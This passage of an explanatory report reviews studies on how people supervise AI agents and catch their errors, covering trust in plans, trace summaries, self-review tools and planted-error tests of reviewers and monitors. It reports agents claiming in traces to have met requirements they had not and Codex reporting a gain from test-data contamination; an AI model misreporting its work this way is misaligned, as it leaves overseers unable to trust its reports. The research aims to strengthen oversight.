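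The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Real projects are also larger, and errors in them have more serious consequences. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to deserve much effort. On the other hand, two thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong in some way, which gave people more reason to be suspicious than a good agent would in daily use.

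### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A supervised agent can also go wrong because a website is designed to mislead. Dark patterns are page designs that manipulate people's choices, such as an already ticked consent box. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone. For another eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, and could stop it if they disagreed with its actions. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

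Across the 16 sites, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising. They avoided it more often when supervising at ten sites, equally often at four and less often at two, although the paper's text reports 14 improvements.

Some of this success was due to Operator itself. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Human judgement probably mattered most on those five.

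| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%, so supervisors still let the manipulation through almost half the time. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so a 15-point difference on a single site could easily be due to chance.

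People avoided more of the manipulation when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed less of it. They reported noticing none in 66% of answers after supervising and 59% after working alone. They often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they hadn't recognised.

Tang and colleagues call this narrowed attention "attentional tunnelling". Supervisors looked at the item the agent had picked and missed the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the site and saw that the bags might be too small. In the office, a manager who reviews only the files on the agent's deletion list could similarly miss a file that should have been on it.

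### Trust in a plausible plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in an agent's planning and actions helps people judge when to trust it. The study analysed the results of 248 people who used a simulated assistant online for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than the models agents use now. Its initial plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

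The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One could only watch, one could edit the plan, one could correct each action, and one could do both. Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

The published figures imply that, among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, 87% of answers expressed trust both when the plan was flawed and when it was correct. Taking part in the agent's work did not improve people's judgement. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, which is what someone would score by trusting every plan. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

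That score slightly understates people's judgment, because a flawed plan can still work. The flawed plan for the credit card task led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The correct plan for the trip to Japan did so in only 6%, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Some of the people who trusted a flawed plan had therefore predicted the outcome correctly. Another flaw was easy to overlook because it depended on a rule from the tutorial that the agent performs only one action per main step. If a plan put two currency trades in one step, the agent would carry out only one of them.

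Editing had mixed effects. With it, 10% to 13% of people succeeded at the currency task, and without it nobody did. But it also damaged good plans. The alarm plan was correct from the start, and the agent completed that task in 95% of fully automatic runs but only 75% of runs where people could edit the plan before the agent carried it out on its own. Letting people correct actions raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, average success ranged from 47% to 56% in the four groups, and He and colleagues found no reliable difference between them.

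The group that could only watch was the most confident. People with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the assistant more, and their trust in the results was slightly less accurate. Neither this study nor the programming study found evidence that people learn when to doubt such systems as they become familiar with them.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

These experiments measure people over a single session. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that the problem grows with use, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent needs to know the work, habitually question results, and keep track of what the agent is doing. People build and keep these abilities by doing the work, which the agent now does for them. As the abilities weaken, people rely more on shortcuts, such as treating a fluent explanation as a sign of accuracy.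 More capable agents make the problem worse, because their remaining failures are rarer and harder to recognise.

The argument applies Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents, and the evidence comes largely from related fields. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss in other automated work, people's own accounts of losing concentration, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes a decline plausible but doesn't show that the same people catch fewer of an agent's errors after a year of supervising it.

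In the silent-defect study, better programmers found more errors, so if using agents erodes programming skill, people should also catch fewer defects. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". But frequent users of agents did no worse than others in the experiment. A modest decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 36, and heavy users may have started out with different skills.

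Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and the person has to follow and authorise a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough while agents keep changing. In the programming study, results improved after feedback, which suggests that people can improve quickly when they find out what they missed, but users of agents rarely get such prompt and complete feedback.

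To keep overseers capable, Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge had warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators stop trusting it. An employer could reduce that risk by planting errors rarely and telling the overseer about each one afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the further risk that employers could use the results to judge workers' performance.

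### When a light check is enough

Checking less is not always a mistake. The 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the AI had done well so far. The ask-or-proceed rule from earlier can show when this makes sense. Suppose a careful review takes five minutes longer than a quick one and raises the chance of catching a silent defect by 60 percentage points. If one job in 20 has such a defect, the careful review is worthwhile only if the defect would cost more than

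5 / (0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 167 minutes

If one job in three has a silent defect, as in the experiment, the threshold is 25 minutes. So a quick look is enough for the layout of an internal memo, but not for the only copy of a contract in an ongoing dispute.

Experienced users may change how they supervise agents rather than supervising them less. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed settled for "efficient, not perfect, oversight", and did some of it before the agent started. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users fits this view. Watching every step is not necessarily better, since in Anthropic's study, testers who had to approve each action refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

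However, some efficient habits, such as relying on passing tests, miss the errors that matter here. One participant in the programming experiment ran some test cases and the ready-made checks, and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

### Telling delegation from over-trust

A person who accepts an agent's work after a glance may have decided that further checking isn't worth the time, or may not realise that the work needs it. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described both. One knowingly skipped checks and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, while another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." The two cases look the same in a log of approvals.

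People should check an agent's work more when an error would do more harm. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the three flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and participants trusted these plans as much as the others. This hints at over-trust, but participants were using imaginary money. A fairer test would vary how much they could actually lose.

Someone who deliberately skims should also know that they might have missed something. So when people in the programming study missed defects but were still highly confident, this suggests over-trust, at least in many cases. Researchers could test this more directly by asking people, before they see the result, which requirements they checked and how likely an error is in the rest.

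*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how an ideal operator would divide their attention in a flight simulation where automation handles one of several tasks, and penalizes departures from that ideal. By this measure, people with consistently reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. A similar calculation for agents would need the rate of silent defects, the harm each one causes and the time it takes to find one, which few workplaces know.

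To test for a decline over time, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and plant errors of known seriousness in their agents' work. If people missed more trivial errors but still caught the serious ones, they would probably be delegating sensibly. If they missed more of both, and a comparison group that regularly worked without an agent did not, that would support Mitchell and colleagues. They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but that could happen because the agent has improved or the reviewer has become quicker. With planted errors, the researcher knows what the person should have caught. An office could run a small version of this test by adding a dummy file, clearly marked as under dispute, to the agent's deletion list and checking whether the manager removes it.

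## Which ways of presenting an agent's work help people find errors?

A full trace is usually too long to read, and a summary can leave out the step that went wrong. If the office agent's trace has 1,500 steps, the manager won't read them all. The summary "Deleted all files over seven years old" takes seconds to read, but it leaves out whether the agent measured each file's age from the date it was opened or the date it was last changed.

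*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, the web-browsing prototype discussed earlier. A new display can change how fast people review an agent's work, how sure they feel and how often they are right, but these don't necessarily change together.

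### Errors missed in the full trace

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once using Magentic-UI's ordinary display of plans, actions, short summaries and screenshots. In the finished attempts, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 price comparisons wrong.

Most of these errors were small but changed the result. The price task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets at the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three added items, but the cart contained only two. Reading the trace more carefully would not have revealed the error.

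Participants found the text repetitive and hard to pick up again after doing something else. Several checked the trace only if the final answer seemed odd, which makes it easy to miss errors that leave the answer looking normal.

### Three shorter formats

In the second study, people returned to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was right. The researchers wrote summaries by hand in three formats, linked them to marked-up screenshots, and left the full trace available:

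- A flowchart had boxes for the main actions and arrows for their order.
- A citation summary justified the answer in a short paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the evidence.
- A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

| Format | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
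|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People were most accurate with the specification, but they also took the longest. They opened the original trace more often with it (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary), so some of its advantage may come from the extra reading. Each format was also tested on a different set of three tasks, two of them with wrong answers, so easier tasks could account for much of the difference.

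### Why a sensible process persuades people

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." It makes sense to consider the process, because a bad one is a warning sign. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a necessary check.

Agents often carry out a sensible process badly. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks sensible for 80% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones. An answer whose process looks sensible then still has about a 46% chance of being wrong, compared with 50% for all answers.

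A flowchart draws attention to whether the steps look reasonable, which is weak evidence that the work is correct. The steps "open the file, check its date, compare the client with the dispute list, delete" look right even if the agent used last year's list. Links to evidence can mislead people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the information they would have relied on themselves.

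A list of actions also shows little about what the agent didn't do, such as a website it never opened. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other formats gave an impression of confidence.

### Faster, but no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Assumptions appeared below the requirements. Clicking any item scrolled the trace and screenshots to the relevant place. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Two answers in each set were wrong.

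The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and ratings can be compared on one scale:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1))

The effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples based on the numbers of observations. For wrong answers that people recognised as wrong, the average time fell from 270.8 to 229.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 61.7. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For comparisons across all answers, the researchers used a version suited to paired data.

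| Outcome | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Speed: time per answer overall | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Accuracy: correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence overall, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, though they found errors about 41 seconds faster with the new one. Accuracy rose slightly only because people wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

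The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were less sure than people who accepted a right one (3.64 compared with 5.05). With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure (4.82 and 4.71), so a manager who double-checks whatever feels doubtful could no longer rely on that doubt to find wrong answers.

The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand but based them on the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if it hadn't. The ticks therefore presented the agent's false claims in a form that was easy to trust.

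All these estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.65 includes zero, and the one for the 0.85 runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made accuracy more similar between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

### When the standard of correctness moves

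A list of requirements works best when people already know what they want, but in the first study they often decided as they went. Some added dishes after seeing the menu or asked for a different file format once they had the results. One person noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough".

Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices. An answer that was right for one of them could therefore be wrong for the others.

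The agent's hidden assumptions seemed to depend on the websites' layout. On the aquarium's website, where Washington State residents had to tick a box to get their price, it consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere. On a children's museum website that listed all prices on one page, it assumed that the user was a resident. Only two participants noticed the aquarium assumption. Listing such assumptions makes them visible, and in the third study three participants disagreed with some of those listed. They also needed a way to change an assumption and rerun the affected steps, which the interface didn't offer.

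The second and third studies avoided this problem by using questions with fixed answers, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about jobs where the goal changes along the way. After seeing the deletion list, the office manager may decide to keep signed contracts regardless of their age. Deleting them would still count as correct on a checklist written at the start.

### Making the agent review its own decisions

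The Microsoft researchers wrote their summaries by hand. In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, presented an automatic way to pick out the decisions that a person should check. It has four steps:

1. A program cuts the trace into pieces, such as a paragraph of the agent's text or a tool call with its result, and gives each piece an identifier.
2. It groups the pieces into "behaviours", each of which connects a demand with the agent's actions and response.
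3. It groups the behaviours by task and links the groups.
4. A language model compares this organised record with the user's request, names a decision worth checking and cites the pieces that support its finding.

The program follows fixed rules in the first three steps, so it can't invent evidence, though the model can still misjudge it.

Sun and colleagues built the method into Codex and made the agent review its work at three points. Before carrying out a plan, it looks for important choices that the request leaves open and asks the user about them. After a tool failure or a change of course, it compares what it did with the original plan. Before reporting a plan's results, it checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions. By default, this last review also runs after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. The agent must inspect the relevant evidence before it records a verdict,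 and a command that ran without an error isn't enough.

They ran Codex with and without these reviews on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one task, the plan gave two measures of success but didn't rank them. Without the reviews, Codex chose one and explained its assumption afterwards, whereas with them it asked before choosing. In another, the best-scoring version of a model had trained on 80 extra examples, eight of which came from the data used to test it. Codex reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points without the reviews, but with them it found the overlap, disclosed it and kept the old version. Each task had only one pair of runs, so the results illustrate how the reviews can work but don't measure how often they will.

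A larger test used 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. Eight models had to identify that decision. Depending on the model, they cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when given the raw trace, and in 37% to 61% when given the organised record. When the researchers examined the failures of three models, they found that the model had been given the evidence every time, so organising it better would not necessarily have helped.

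In 50 sessions with nothing worth raising, GLM-5.3 raised a false alarm in 16%, down from 36% with the raw trace, while GPT-5.6 Luna raised one in 84%. A manager who got warnings about most harmless jobs would soon click past them, as people do with permission prompts. These accuracy figures are also for models, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether people who receive the disclosures find more errors, how confident they become or how long they spend reading.

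### A plan that exposes its assumptions

It is cheaper to catch a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it, but people often skim plans too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers then built Waypoint, which they presented in November 2026. It turns a coding agent's plan into a structured document that a developer authorises:

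1. The agent studies the code and writes a plan, but may not change anything else in the project.
2. The plan states what it excludes and which sources the agent couldn't reach. It labels each assumption as seen in the code, taken from a named source, due for testing later, or merely asserted. It also explains important choices and the alternatives that the agent rejected.
3. Each phase ends with acceptance criteria. Some name a command and its expected result, and others need a person's judgement.
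4. The developer can comment on a passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion. The agent then produces a new version, and this can repeat.
5. When the developer accepts the plan, the agent carries it out and attaches evidence to each criterion it can check. It can't sign off the ones left for a person.

Assumptions count as accepted unless the developer rejects them. Felder and colleagues chose this to avoid another series of compulsory clicks, but it also means that an assumption is accepted even if the developer never reads it. In the office, a line such as "The dispute list is up to date (asserted, not checked)" would show the manager what to check.

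Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, in an application they didn't know.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time: reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Time: agent's later implementation | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Confidence: felt in control, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
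| Confidence: would let the agent proceed, from 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Fifteen of the 16 developers said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but scores on a three-question quiz testing that understanding showed no significant difference. A quiz this short could miss a moderate improvement, but the Microsoft interface had also raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

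Waypoint changed what developers asked for. With it, they made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with six in ordinary plan mode, and 15 corrections to what the software should do, compared with seven. They commented less on how the plan looked. The agents later followed 31 of 33 accepted requests from Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from ordinary ones, though the two sets had different kinds of requests.

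All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required features, so the tests showed no difference in accuracy. The tests were not exhaustive, and one implementation from an ordinary plan passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. The developers never saw the finished code, so the study doesn't show whether Waypoint would have helped them find that omission.

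The extra review took almost ten minutes, including time when the agent revised the plan. If a wrong assumption takes two hours to repair, the review saves time overall only if it prevents such a mistake in at least about one job in 12. Several developers seemed to make a similar judgement, preferring Waypoint for large or risky changes and the faster mode for small ones.

### The office report, rewritten

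An agent that reports only "I checked every file" gives the manager nothing to verify. The example report below covers the same job and includes evidence for each statement. Its numbers are invented.

| Heading | Statement | Evidence attached |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be undone | I permanently deleted 7 files that were too large for the recycle bin. | Each file's name, client and date, with the delete command |
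| Not opened | I did not open 30 files: 22 need a password and 8 would not load. All are still in the folder. | The 30 names and error messages |
| Opened | I opened 370 files. I deleted 212, including the 7 above, and kept 158. | The log of opened files, and the 205 files in the recycle bin |
| Choice made for you | I measured age from a file's last change, not from its opening. | 26 files that I kept but the other rule would delete |
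| Choice made for you | I looked for each client's name on the dispute list of 3 March. | 18 old files that I kept, two with doubtful name matches |
| Not established | I don't know whether any dispute began after 3 March. | None |

The manager can start by checking the seven permanent deletions, the two doubtful names and the date of the list, which might take five minutes. If they prefer the other rule for age, the 26 affected files are ready to review. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A link to seven named files meets that condition better than a paragraph of reasoning.

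The harness should fill in the first three rows of the table. If the agent fills them in, its mistakes could look as trustworthy as they did with the green ticks. Only the agent can explain its choices, but it may leave out any that it didn't realise it was making.

Fixed headings help people notice omissions, because readers will question a blank line under "Not opened" but not a smooth paragraph that leaves out the same information. Even AI reviewers have trouble finding omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems, which together found 93 of the errors. The seven they missed were all deletions of information.

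Nobody has tested this version of the report with managers. The Microsoft results suggest it would save them time, but give less reason to expect they would find more errors. It also comes too late for the seven files at the top, because the agent should have shown a permission prompt before deleting them.

### Making the reader commit first

Designers can also require people to think before they accept a result, for example by writing down their own answer before they see the machine's. Such a step is called a cognitive forcing function. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people, these steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people found the most effective ones frustrating. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this experiment to the review of agents' work.

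The effect doesn't always appear. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on AI plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

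People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither differed reliably from people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore shows that the choice of question affects how often people accept flawed work, but not that asking even the better question helps more than asking none.

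An adjusted analysis in the same paper links the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than asking no question. In that analysis, people also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the reverse of the raw scores, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination didn't reliably improve accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental load between the groups, but they don't report how many minutes each question added.

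Before opening the agent's report on the office job, the manager could list the clients whose files must stay, then compare it with the agent's list. Unlike a general question about assumptions, this produces a list that can expose a missing client. It might take three minutes, and the manager needs to have that time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that adding a forcing step without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases.

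### Planting errors to measure accuracy

An employer can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by planting known errors in the work they review, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommended. None of the designs above provides that measurement. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the people testing them already know. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for companies whose agents do AI research. A company would hide flaws, such as a code change with a back door, among its agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the staff.

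Outside researchers have tested some companies' monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the staff who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's permission study planted a dangerous command, but its subjects were hired testers who each saw only one such command.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors a manager catches. If a manager catches six out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. Catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%, but planting 100 errors at one a week would take almost two years. Someone also has to prepare each error and remove the ones the manager misses. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate everyday performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

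Telling people what they missed may be more useful than the score, as it seemed to be in the programming experiment. A manager who learns the same afternoon that they missed a disputed file still has time to recheck the rest of that day's list.
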